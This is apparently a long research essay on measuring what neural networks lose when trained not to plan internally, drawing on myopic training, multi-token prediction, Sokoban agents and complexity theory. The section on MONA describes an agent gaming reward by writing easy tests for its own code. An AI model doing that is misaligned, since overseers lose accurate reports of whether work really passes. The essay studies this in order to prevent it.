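$$\tilde\theta\in\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

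In words, if we take the hidden states of the past as given, no other weights would make better predictions in the present. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best such model and the best model of any kind:

$$\text{myopia gap}=\min_{\tilde\theta\ \text{myopic}}\ell(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta)-\min_{\theta}\ell(\theta,\dots,\theta).$$

Like the capability cost, this gap compares the best model of each kind and cannot be negative. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent without the second sum leads to a myopic model, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface, which real networks don't have. A measured gap can therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

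A small gap tells us that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching. It doesn't tell us whether a particular trained model pre-caches. For a model with weights $\theta^*$, the *local myopia bonus* measures how much better its present predictions could be if it stopped preparing for later ones:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_i\big[\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*)-\ell_i(\theta^*,\dots,\theta^*,\theta)\big].$$

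To estimate it, the researchers trained a second model that took its past hidden states from a frozen copy of the first, so the second model could use all its own computation for the current prediction.

### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which pre-caching is clearly useful. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

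$$y_n=\begin{cases}x_n & \text{if } z_n=0,\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n=1.\end{cases}$$

The easiest method is to compute $\sin(10x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives, store it, and add up ten stored values at later positions. The sine is useless for the output at position $n$. A model that hasn't stored these sines has to compute ten at once in its last layer. The researchers trained two-layer transformers and divided each loss by $p$, so a model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

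| $p$ | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

Probes could read the sine from the first layer of the ordinary models, even at $p=0.01$, where about 90% of the stored sines are never needed. The myopic models did little better than always answering zero.

These results show that transformers can learn to pre-cache. The model computes a sine from a present input and stores it because it may be needed later. This isn't planning, since the model has no future actions to represent and no consequences to evaluate. In terms of the earlier breakdown, the inability to plan adds no loss on this task, and nearly the whole gap is collateral damage.

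Multiplication gives a less artificial example. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. For four-digit times eight-digit numbers, the ordinary model gave the exact answer 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. In another test, they padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. When they increased the padded length from five to ten digits, the ordinary model improved, presumably because it used the extra positions for calculation, but the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Some of the computation the myopic model lost may have been look-ahead, in which the model works out later digits of the answer in advance, but much of it could have been the calculation of partial products.

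### GPT-2 and Pythia

For ordinary text, the researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They also trained a model that could not read any hidden states from earlier positions, so it had to predict each token from only the one before it.

| Model | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, with past states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
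| No access to past states | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Context reduces the loss from 5.33 to 3.28 nats, a benefit of 2.05 nats, so the myopic model loses only about 6% of that benefit. The local myopia bonus is 0.02 nats, so the ordinary model gives up very little immediate accuracy to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward.

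The gap may be small partly because the texts were short. At the start of a text, the myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one, because it could use all of its computation for the next token. It fell behind as the text grew longer, because the ordinary model had more earlier positions at which to compute information for later tokens. A model trained on sequences of thousands of tokens might therefore lose more from myopic training. The models were also trained on only about 2.4 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 20 or so that make the best use of training compute, and may not have trained long enough to learn much pre-caching. The gap is also an average over all tokens, so it could hide large losses on the few that depend on planning.

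To study larger models, Wu and colleagues used the Pythia family, with sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model further, either ordinarily or myopically, on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The myopia gap increased with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. This is the only evidence on how the gap changes with scale, and it suggests that results from GPT-2 may underestimate the gap in large models.

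But each model had already completed its full ordinary training, which rewards pre-caching. Myopic training stops rewarding pre-caching features but doesn't penalize them, so they disappear only where they interfere with present predictions. Any that survive would make the gap too small. But larger models may have come to depend more on pre-caching, and 640 million tokens may not be enough to learn a replacement. In that case, part of the gap's increase with model size would come from greater reliance on old features rather than a greater loss of capability.

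### Three ways in which a feature can arise

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, examined more closely what myopic training removes. They chose one hidden state, at layer $k$ and position $i$, and asked where the training signal for its features comes from. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ the same loss with a stop-gradient on the chosen hidden state. The full gradient is then the sum of three parts:

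$$\nabla L=\underbrace{\nabla\big(L_i-L_i^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla\big(L_j-L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big)}_{\text{pre-cached}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\nabla L_j^{\mathrm{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}.$$

The direct part reinforces features that help with the current prediction, and the pre-cached part reinforces features that help with later ones. The shared part doesn't pass through the chosen hidden state, but it still affects that state because the model uses the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at one position, the model learns to compute it there and also computes it at positions where it has no immediate use.

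Myopic training removes only the pre-cached part. If planning improves the immediate prediction anywhere in the training text, a myopic model can learn to plan there and use the same circuit everywhere else. To prevent this, Rofin and colleagues gave some of their models separate weights for the earlier and later parts of each sequence.

They tested the consequences on two small tasks, each with ten random input tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. In *Majority*, the model has to output the most frequent token. A single attention layer can count the tokens, and myopic models solved the task. In *Conditioned Majority*, the model has to output the token that most often came directly after an "A". This takes two attention layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous token and records whether it was an "A". In the second, the output position uses those records to count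 the tokens that followed an "A".

| | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 100% |
| Majority, separate weights | 100% | 96% |
| Conditioned Majority | 99% | 76% |
| Conditioned Majority, separate weights | 100% | 76% |

The record "the previous token was an A" doesn't help predict the next input token, which is random. Myopic training therefore doesn't reinforce it, and the two-layer circuit never forms. The same applies to other circuits in which one attention layer prepares information for the next, such as the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. An induction head copies earlier text, which is not planning. The damage may be smaller in ordinary text than on this task, because knowing the previous token usually helps predict the next one, so the record can arise as a breadcrumb.

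Rofin and colleagues found a similar problem in the board game Othello. They trained a transformer to predict legal moves in games where every move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so planning can't improve the model's predictions. Yet myopic training was much less stable, ended at a lower accuracy and produced a poorer representation of the board.

For the ordinary model, they also measured how far each part of the gradient moved the representation of a square toward its final form. For squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next, the direct part had no measurable effect, but the pre-cached and shared parts both moved the representation toward its final form. A model that tracks the board needs to remember such squares because they may matter several moves later, and myopic training removes one of the two signals for doing so. The Othello results come from a single training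 run, but they agree with those from the smaller tasks.

### Why does the gap vary so much on text?

Rofin and colleagues also trained small four-layer language models on children's stories. Averaged over ten runs, the myopic models had a loss of 3.29 nats and the ordinary ones 2.53. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, a much larger model. If the gap measured mainly planning, and larger models planned more, we would expect GPT-2 to have the larger gap.

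The results may differ partly because the studies blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues blocked it before the model computes keys and values from earlier hidden states, so later losses still train the key and value weights. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it afterwards. Taken literally, this means that the model can learn to compute keys and values only from each token's attention to itself, which is poor training for attending to earlier tokens. The texts, model sizes and amount of training also differed, so we can't say how much each factor contributed. Running both versions on the same model and data would be an easy way to measure the effect of where the gradient is blocked, but no one appears to have done this.

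Probes found grammatical features, such as parts of speech, about equally well in both kinds of story model. The feature that depended most on pre-caching was how far into the original story a token came. Tracking this may help a model tell a coherent story, but it doesn't require the model to work out what will happen next.

The experimenter could reduce the collateral damage by supplying the missing circuits in another way, for example by adding a small reward for representing the previous token at every position. If the reward works, myopic models should solve Conditioned Majority, and the gap on text should shrink. The remaining gap would include other kinds of preparation, such as the stored sines, so the experimenter would also have to report the gap on tasks that need preparation but no planning.

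### Look-ahead that serves the present prediction

Myopic training can also leave planning intact. It removes the reward for helping later predictions, but look-ahead often helps with the current one. For example, a model predicts "a" or "an" more accurately if it already represents the noun that will follow, so the loss on the article alone rewards this look-ahead.

The path-star task is a more demanding example. A network can trace the path back from the goal while it processes the last token, one connection per layer. Every step contributes to the immediate prediction, so the gradient still trains the whole chain. A short path-star graph would therefore be a useful test of whether a myopic model still looks ahead. Accuracy above chance would show that it does, but chance accuracy would be ambiguous, because myopic training may have blocked the circuit that pairs the two ends of each connection.

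An experimenter could discourage look-ahead within one forward pass by blocking gradients between layers instead of between positions. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues did this in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), but their aim was to make it easier to train one model across many loosely connected computers. They split language models into two or four blocks of layers and trained each block to predict the next token through its own temporary output network, so no block was trained to help the blocks above it.

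A model with 125 million parameters and four blocks had a loss 0.132 nats higher than with ordinary training. The later blocks barely improved on the first block's prediction, a pattern the researchers call "representation myopia". Giving each temporary output network an attention layer reduced the difference to 0.078 nats, and also training the first block to predict the token after next reduced it to 0.074. Almost half of the original difference therefore came from how each block was trained, not from the barrier between blocks. Each block can still look ahead within its own layers, so this method would need the full check for planning too.

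Rofin and colleagues found evidence that pre-caching is not the main source of look-ahead in Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They broke the model's activations into some 16,000 features, removed each feature at one token, and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. Features with an unusually high ratio often had to do with computer code. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict tokens several positions ahead from the model's activations. If pre-caching were the main source of this information, the map should rely on features with a high ratio, but it relied on them less than on others.

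Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning, which seems too broad a conclusion. Look-ahead here means only that a linear map can predict later tokens, whether or not the model uses that information to choose its output. The map is also trained on average text, where most later tokens follow from topic and grammar, so rare cases of planning would hardly affect it. Planning that helps with the current prediction would also count as a breadcrumb. Still, the experiment suggests that removing pre-caching would leave most of the readable information about later tokens in place, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent planning this way.

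### Rewarding prediction of later tokens

The opposite experiment is to reward a model for predicting several tokens ahead. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, compared several ways to do this in models with about 1.4 billion parameters. Some add output layers that predict each of the next few tokens. Their own method adds a small network that predicts the model's later hidden states. After training, they used linear probes to test how well the hidden states predicted later tokens, and they calculated

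$$\text{anticipation cost}=\frac{\text{increase in next-token loss}}{\text{gain in accuracy at predicting later tokens}}.$$

Suppose a method raises the next-token loss by 0.004 bits per byte and improves the probes' accuracy by 8 percentage points in total. The loss then rises by 0.0005 bits per byte for each point of accuracy gained.

Most methods made later tokens easier to predict but the next token harder. For two of the methods from earlier work, the anticipation cost was about a hundred times that of the best version of LightMTP. The exact ratios are unreliable, because the best version predicted the next token almost as well as ordinary training did, so its anticipation cost was close to zero and a small error in it would change the ratios a lot. But the wide range shows that the trade-off between predicting the next token and predicting later ones depends heavily on the method.

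Anticipation cost measures the penalty for adding information about later tokens. The model may not use that information, so despite its name, anticipation cost doesn't estimate what a network loses without planning. One change to LightMTP, for example, made later tokens easier to predict but made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

The study's results on Countdown, a number puzzle, are more relevant. The player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and a careless first step can make the target unreachable. Models trained with the ordinary objective solved 46.4% of problems with new targets. Training models to predict the next eight tokens raised this to 58.9% with the best older method and to 56.7% with LightMTP. The target also stayed reachable more often after the first step. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that the models plan ahead. This is plausible, but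 the evidence is behavioral, and better heuristics for the first step could produce the same pattern.

If ordinary training misses the gain of up to 12.5 points, the ordinarily trained model isn't the best unrestricted model, and a myopia gap measured against it understates the loss. The failure of ordinary training on path-star graphs also suggests that it is a poor baseline for some tasks. For tasks like these, the experimenter should compare the myopic model with the best model trained to predict further ahead.

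### Short horizons in reinforcement learning

Ordinary language-model training is already myopic in one respect, because it never gives the model credit for choosing a word that leads to an easier continuation. The training text is fixed, so the model's prediction at one position doesn't change the words that follow. The model does get credit for hidden states that help with later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions change what happens next, and training gives them credit for later rewards.

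The usual way to shorten the agent's horizon is to lower the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Training maximizes the expected value of

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. With $\gamma=0$, only the immediate reward counts.

A low discount factor changes what the agent is trying to achieve, which makes it a poor way to measure the value of planning. Consider a Sokoban position in which one route puts a box on a target two steps from now, for 1 point, but makes the level unsolvable. A slower route finishes the level in 20 steps, for 10 points. If we ignore the other rewards, the discounted values are:

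| Discount factor | Quick box, then stuck | Finished level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

With a discount factor of 0.8, even an agent that plans perfectly should take the quick box. Its solve rate would fall even though it could still find the solution, because the discounted reward for solving the level is now smaller than the reward for the quick box. A heuristic agent trained with a factor of 0.97 might solve far more levels without planning.

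A network trained on a single-step objective may still benefit from planning many steps ahead. Leela's policy network is the clearest example. Training rewards it only for matching the tree search's choice in the present position, yet Jenner and colleagues found that it looks ahead. The tree search's choice depends on the distant consequences of each move, and working out those consequences internally is one way to predict that choice.

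### Approval from a far-sighted overseer

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", makes deliberate use of such targets. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2025 to stop agents from learning strategies that take several steps to exploit a flaw in the reward. The agent gets no credit for what happens after an action. Instead, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be in the long run. If $A(s_t,a_t)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, training maximizes

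$$r_t+A(s_t,a_t)$$

for each step on its own.

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the model to write easy tests, because they increase its reward in the second step. Under MONA, easy tests bring no such benefit, and the model has to write tests that the overseer considers good. The method removes the incentive to set up a later reward that the overseer would not endorse.

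An agent trained with MONA may still plan, because it may look ahead to work out what the overseer will approve. The difference in performance between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning also doesn't measure the value of internal planning, because it depends on the overseer's judgment. The agent does worse if the overseer misjudges which actions are useful, however well it plans. With an excellent overseer, it may lose nothing, whether it plans internally or has learned the overseer's preferences as heuristics.

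An overseer could still be useful in an experiment on planning. In Sokoban, the overseer could be a solver that scores every action by how much closer it brings the level to completion. The experimenter could train two agents on these scores with a discount factor of zero and penalize look-ahead representations in only one of them. Both agents would have the same goal and the same accurate feedback about distant consequences. If the penalized agent passed the full check for planning, the difference in their solve rates would no longer depend on how far ahead the reward accounts for consequences, though it would still include any other harm the penalty did to the agent.

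## Which combination of results would settle the question?

A single verified planning-free network that plays well puts an upper limit on the capability loss at its budget, but failed attempts don't establish a lower limit, because a better planning-free network may exist that nobody has found. Suppose the best unrestricted Sokoban agent solves 90% of levels, and 40 attempts to train a planning-free agent all end at 75% or below. If the next attempt reaches 88%, the loss is at most 2 points, regardless of the earlier failures.

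Let $\theta_f$ be a planning-free network and $\theta_u$ an unrestricted one, both within budget $B$, and let $c$ be a score that no planning-free network within that budget can exceed. The performance gap $G(B)$ then lies between two limits:

$$P(\theta_u)-c\ \le\ G(B)\ \le\ \max_{\theta\in U(B)}P(\theta)-P(\theta_f).$$

The upper limit on how much performance an agent loses without planning depends on the best unrestricted network, which the experimenter can only estimate, and it rises if someone finds a better one. But no agent can solve more than 100% of levels, so if a planning-free agent solves 97%, the lack of planning lowers its score by at most 3 percentage points, however good other agents become.

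The lower limit requires a value for $c$, and no number of training runs can establish one, because training can fail for reasons unrelated to what a network can compute. On path-star graphs, for example, small transformers failed in every run with one input format and succeeded in every run with another.

### What can theorems rule out?

On path-star graphs, $c$ follows from the design of the task, because a network that can't look ahead has to guess which arm to take. For Sokoban, the best hope of a proof is in complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input.

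Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a threshold circuit of constant depth can simulate a transformer. Each gate checks whether the number of ones among its inputs is above or below some threshold. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length $n$, but the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length. Complexity theorists call the class of problems these circuits can solve TC$^0$.

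The theorem assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, that every number in it has on the order of $\log n$ bits, and that its feedforward parts need little memory. It also assumes that the transformer answers without reading its own earlier output. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far more bits than any real network uses, so the precision assumption does not stop the theorem from applying to real networks.

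Hearn and Demaine's *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* proves a matching result about the difficulty of Sokoban. They arranged boxes into gadgets that work like logic gates. In the AND gadget, the player must move two boxes before a third can be pushed without getting permanently stuck. By connecting gadgets, they translated any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, into a Sokoban level that is solvable exactly when the answer to the problem is yes. Their proof doesn't need the fixed walls that Culberson's earlier proof used.

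Together, the two results imply that no transformer of the kind described can tell, for boards of every size, whether a level has a solution. Unlike many results of this type, this one doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. Every problem these transformers can solve needs only a logarithmic amount of memory, and mathematicians have proved that some problems in PSPACE need more. The argument assumes only that the translation into Sokoban needs little memory, as translations built from gadgets usually do.

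The theorem lowers $P(\theta_u)$ along with $c$, because an unrestricted transformer with the same number of layers fails on the same boards. It therefore doesn't set a lower limit on what a network loses when it cannot plan. Even a recurrent planner that runs for a polynomial number of steps would fail on some of these boards, unless PSPACE equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

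To tell fast and slow computation apart, we need problems that a network can solve with many steps in a row but not with a few. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "inherently serial". They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that some problems in P can't be solved much faster with more parallel processors, and they construct decision problems in which even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. Feedforward networks of fixed depth can't solve these in general, but recurrent networks and models that write out their reasoning may be able to. This isn't a result about planning, because a recurrent network might need many steps in a row to keep track of objects it can't see, without representing any of its own future actions.

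The theorems also have little bearing on the levels that researchers use, because they apply to boards that grow without limit, while the standard levels have 64 playable squares. For any one layout of walls, four boxes and a player can occupy those squares in at most about 38 million ways. Taufeeque and colleagues used A* to solve such levels optimally on one processor, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes. The median solution in the unfiltered training set takes 30 steps, and randomly generated levels don't contain elaborate logic gates. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice, or solve them well enough.

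The theorem and the agent's task also differ. Hearn and Demaine's result is about whether a level has a solution, while an agent has to choose one push at a time, with the board serving as its memory between pushes. A network too shallow to determine whether a level has a solution might still choose good pushes.

Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) come closer to practice in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* They show how to turn a backward search from the goal into the layers of a network, and how large the resulting network is for six standard planning problems. In five of them, each layer tracks relations among a fixed number of objects, although in four of those five the number of layers grows with the problem. In the sixth, Sokoban, layers have to track more objects at once as the problem grows. Mao and colleagues suggest that small networks may not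 exist for problems in which space or other resources are scarce. Their proofs construct networks that are large enough, so they don't rule out smaller ones that work differently.

In their experiments, a three-layer network trained to route trucks between fewer than 10 cities solved every problem with 10 cities, but only 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose number of layers grew with the map solved all of them. In Blocks World, where the task was to clear the blocks off a given block, shallow and deep networks both succeeded every time, because dropping blocks onto the table always works eventually. But with 50 blocks, the shallow network took 15.7 steps on average and the deep one took 3.5. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference, so an experiment in Sokoban should also report the length of solutions.

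### One experiment with five kinds of agent

No theorem gives a useful lower limit on how much agents lose without internal planning on ordinary levels, so the case that they lose a lot has to rest on a serious but failed attempt to prevent the loss. An experiment could combine two constraints that are likely to fail in different ways. One group of DRC agents trains from the start with a penalty on look-ahead representations. Another group trains normally, loses its planning circuit, and then retrains with the circuit held at fixed values. If a check finds that planning has regrown, the experimenter deletes the new circuit and retrains again, up to a preset number of rounds.

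Each constraint needs a *sham intervention*, which puts a similar burden on the agent without targeting planning. The penalty on floor marks and the random deletion of channels can serve as the shams. The experiment then has five groups: two constrained, two sham, and one unrestricted.

All groups get the same total compute, including any training done before a deletion. They also get the same number of trial runs for choosing settings such as the learning rate. If the experimenter tries 30 combinations of settings for the unrestricted agents, the penalized agents also get 30, with the weight of the penalty as one of the settings varied. Every final agent then goes through the full check for planning. The people who interpret an agent's plans shouldn't know which group it came from, because part of the evidence that it evaluates plans comes from looking at examples.

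The experimenter should grade levels by how far ahead an agent has to look. Solution length is an imperfect grade, since a long solution may consist of obvious pushes. A program that looks exactly $h$ pushes ahead could grade levels better. It rates each resulting position by the total distance from the boxes to their nearest targets, makes the most promising push, and repeats. The smallest $h$ with which it solves a level is that level's *foresight depth*. The measure doesn't depend on any network, though a different rating rule would give different depths.

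The unrestricted agents must also be able to solve the levels, or every group will fail and the gap will be zero. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their DRC agent to larger boards and tested it on zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything larger, no matter how much thinking time it had. The trained weights are probably the cause. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that the agent solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4.

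### Why at least three budgets?

Here are two possible outcomes of a hypothetical experiment. The budgets are relative to the compute of the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained.

| Budget | Unrestricted agents | Planning-free agents, if compute makes up for the loss | Planning-free agents, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% | 73% |

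An experiment run only at the middle budget would show a 10-point gap in either case. In the third column, planning-free agents with four times the compute always match unrestricted ones. In the last column, the gap grows from 4 to 15 points, and even the largest planning-free agents are 7 points below unrestricted agents with a quarter of the compute.

The choice of scale can change the apparent trend. Taufeeque and colleagues report how often a DRC agent and a feedforward agent solved levels at four stages of training. Both agents appear to plan, and a probe on the feedforward agent predicted the directions of future box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. The gap between their solve rates therefore does not measure the capability a network loses when it cannot plan internally, but it does show how a gap can develop over training.

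| Training steps | Feedforward, unfiltered | DRC, unfiltered | Feedforward, medium | DRC, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

Whether the feedforward agent appears to catch up with the DRC agent depends on the scale. On unfiltered levels, the gap in solve rate shrinks from 7.6 percentage points at the first stage to 1.4 at the last, but the feedforward agent fails 2.7 times as many levels as the DRC agent at the first stage and 3 times as many at the last. It also needs ten times as many training steps to reach 95.4% and four times as many to reach 97.9%. The experimenter should therefore choose the scale in advance and include levels that no group solves almost perfectly.

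### How many networks does it take?

Agents trained in the same way differ by chance, because they start from different random weights and play different games. Suppose solve rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ of 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the number of runs per group is approximately

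$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times9}{25}\approx5.6,$$

or 6 after rounding up. The formula is slightly optimistic for such small groups, and a standard $t$-test needs 7.

Testing on more levels can't replace these runs. Suppose an experimenter trains one agent of each kind and tests both on 10,000 levels. Each solve rate is then accurate to about 0.4 points, but two agents trained in exactly the same way would still differ by at least 5 points about a quarter of the time. A 5-point gap would therefore be weak evidence of a difference between the two ways of training. Schwethelm and colleagues took a similar precaution when they estimated the uncertainty of their scaling law, resampling whole combinations of budget and architecture instead of treating all 116 runs as independent.

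With 6 runs for each of five groups at three budgets, the experiment needs 90 final agents. Training them at the budgets above would take about 160 times the compute used to train the original DRC agent, not counting any tuning.

Agents with the look-ahead penalty need to be tested directly against agents with the sham penalty. Suppose the look-ahead group falls 5 points short of unrestricted agents, which is statistically significant, and the sham group falls 3 points short, which isn't. Those two results alone don't show that the look-ahead penalty does something the sham doesn't. The two groups differ by only 2 points, and detecting a difference that small takes 36 runs per group.

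Averages can also mislead, because the capability cost depends on the best network of each kind. If solve rates follow a bell curve, the best of six runs is expected to be about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose planning-free agents average 5 points less than unrestricted ones, but have a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 3. The expected gap between the best agents is then only $5-1.27\times(6-3)\approx1.2$ points. The experimenter should report both the average gap and the gap between the best agents, and retest the best agents on new levels, since some of them will have scored well partly by luck.

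### When does "no difference" mean no cost?

Failing to detect a gap does not show that there is none. With 6 runs per group and a measured gap of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to 5 points. This is compatible with no gap, but also with the 5-point gap that the experiment was meant to detect. If the absence of a significant difference counted as evidence that planning has no value, training fewer agents would make that conclusion easier to reach.

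To claim that there is no important cost, the experimenter has to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest loss that would still count as negligible, and show that the true gap is probably smaller. Since the capability cost can't be negative, only the upper end of the interval matters. If the margin is $m$ points and the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of success takes about $111/m^2$ runs per group with the same variation as before:

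| Margin | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 |
| 3 points | 13 |
| 2 points | 28 |
| 1 point | 112 |

If the true gap is 1 point, a margin of 2 points also takes 112 runs, because the true gap is only 1 point below the margin. If the experimenter will claim success when either of the two constrained groups passes, each test must be stricter, which raises the 28 runs to 36.

Experimenters have to fix the margin before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who finds an upper limit of 2.7 points can decide whether 3 points is negligible based on the conclusion they hoped for. One way to choose the margin is to estimate how much extra training would make up for the loss. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC agent gained 6.2 points on medium levels when training doubled from 1 to 2 billion steps. At that rate, making up a loss of 2 points would take about 25% more training, which a developer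 might accept.

The margin also has to cover any drop in score that undetected planning hides. If the upper end of the interval is 1.8 points, and planning too rare for the check to find could have raised the agents' score by 0.6 points, the true drop could be 2.4 points. The results then don't support the claim at a margin of 2 points, and more training runs won't change that if the check stays as it is.

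### How to read the results

| Result | Belief that should change | Belief that should not change |
|---|---|---|
| The check finds no planning, and the gap is within the margin. | That this standard of play requires planning at this budget. It doesn't. | That planning may matter at larger budgets or on levels that need more foresight. |
| The same multiple of compute closes the gap at every budget. | That planning is indispensable on these levels. It saves a known amount of compute. | That the multiple could change beyond the largest budget tested. |
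| The gap grows with budget or foresight depth under both constraints, and the shams do little harm. | That heuristics can cheaply replace planning. This becomes much less likely. | That a better planning-free network could exist. |
| Planning reappears. | That the constraint prevents planning. | Any estimate of the cost, because the agents aren't planning-free. |
| The constraints give different gaps. | That both produce the best planning-free agents. At least one doesn't. | That the cost could be as small as the smaller gap, or smaller still. |
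| The shams do as much harm as the constraints. | That the gap measures the loss of planning. | That planning may be valuable, or may not be. |

If the two constraints give different results, the smaller loss among agents that pass the check sets the upper limit on the loss from not planning. Suppose unrestricted agents solve 90% of levels, penalized agents 84% and agents with deleted circuits 75%. If both constrained groups pass, the loss from not planning is at most 6 percentage points. Averaging the two gaps to get 10.5 would be wrong, because the larger gap reflects only that deletion is a worse way to obtain an agent that doesn't plan. If the penalized agents fail the check, their result no longer counts, and the upper limit rises to 15 points.

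A network's return to planning during training is also easy to overinterpret. It shows that the network can relearn to plan, which is useful to anyone who hopes to prevent it. But the planning circuit may return because the remaining weights make it easy to relearn, even if heuristics would have worked almost as well.

The first result in the table would settle the question for the tasks and budget tested, as long as other researchers can confirm that the agents don't plan. The third result cannot settle it because it depends on how hard people have looked for alternatives. The experimenters could strengthen it by inviting others to submit planning-free agents and publishing the levels, the budget and most of the tests for planning, while keeping some tests back for the final evaluation. If many capable teams tried for several years to close the gap and it stayed wide, the best explanation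 would be that agents perform much worse without internal planning, although this would still not be proved.

### From Sokoban to language models

Look-ahead has appeared in networks as different as the DRC agent and Leela's policy network, so training may produce it in language models too. This is the starting point of the best argument that such results carry over to language models. Many language tasks also require long chains of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues argue that even school math problems resemble evaluating a network of arithmetic operations in which each result depends on earlier ones. Text is also far more varied than Sokoban levels, and in the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, more variety makes search more valuable. A large loss in performance in Sokoban might therefore underestimate the loss in language models.

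The best counterargument is that a language model can plan in writing. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output, since every word it writes adds a step of computation. Liu and colleagues cite results on four sets of math problems in which longer chains of reasoning did consistently better than majority votes among separate answers with the same total number of tokens. A model that couldn't plan internally might therefore keep most of its ability by writing its plans down. A Sokoban agent can't do this, and a lack of foresight also does more harm in Sokoban than in most ordinary text.

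The second argument seems stronger for models that may write as much as they like, and the first for models that have to answer at once. An experiment on language models should therefore measure the loss in accuracy both with and without written reasoning. Suppose an unrestricted model solves 60% of a set of problems without written reasoning and 85% with it, while a model that cannot plan internally solves 35% and 83%. Preventing internal planning would lower accuracy by 25 points without written reasoning and by 2 points with it. The 2-point loss is the relevant figure for a developer worried about hidden objectives if the model always reasons in writing and follows the plan it writes.

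Researchers chose Sokoban because it seems to demand planning, so a large drop in performance when a network cannot plan internally would be unsurprising, and weak evidence about ordinary text. A drop near zero would be more informative, because it would mean that heuristics had replaced planning in a game that seems to leave little room for them. But Sokoban levels all follow the same few rules, and heuristics that work on them might not work on the variety of problems that people give to language models.

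The check for planning would be harder to carry over to language models than the training methods. In Sokoban, researchers know that a plan should contain a direction for each square. Nobody knows what a plan in text should contain, so failing to find one would be much less convincing evidence that the model doesn't plan. Researchers could test chess transformers and path-star graphs first, because in both they know which future steps matter. Before running the same protocol there, they could publish predictions based on the Sokoban results, for example that the gap will grow with the number of moves an agent has to foresee. If those predictions failed in chess, researchers would have little reason to trust them for language models.
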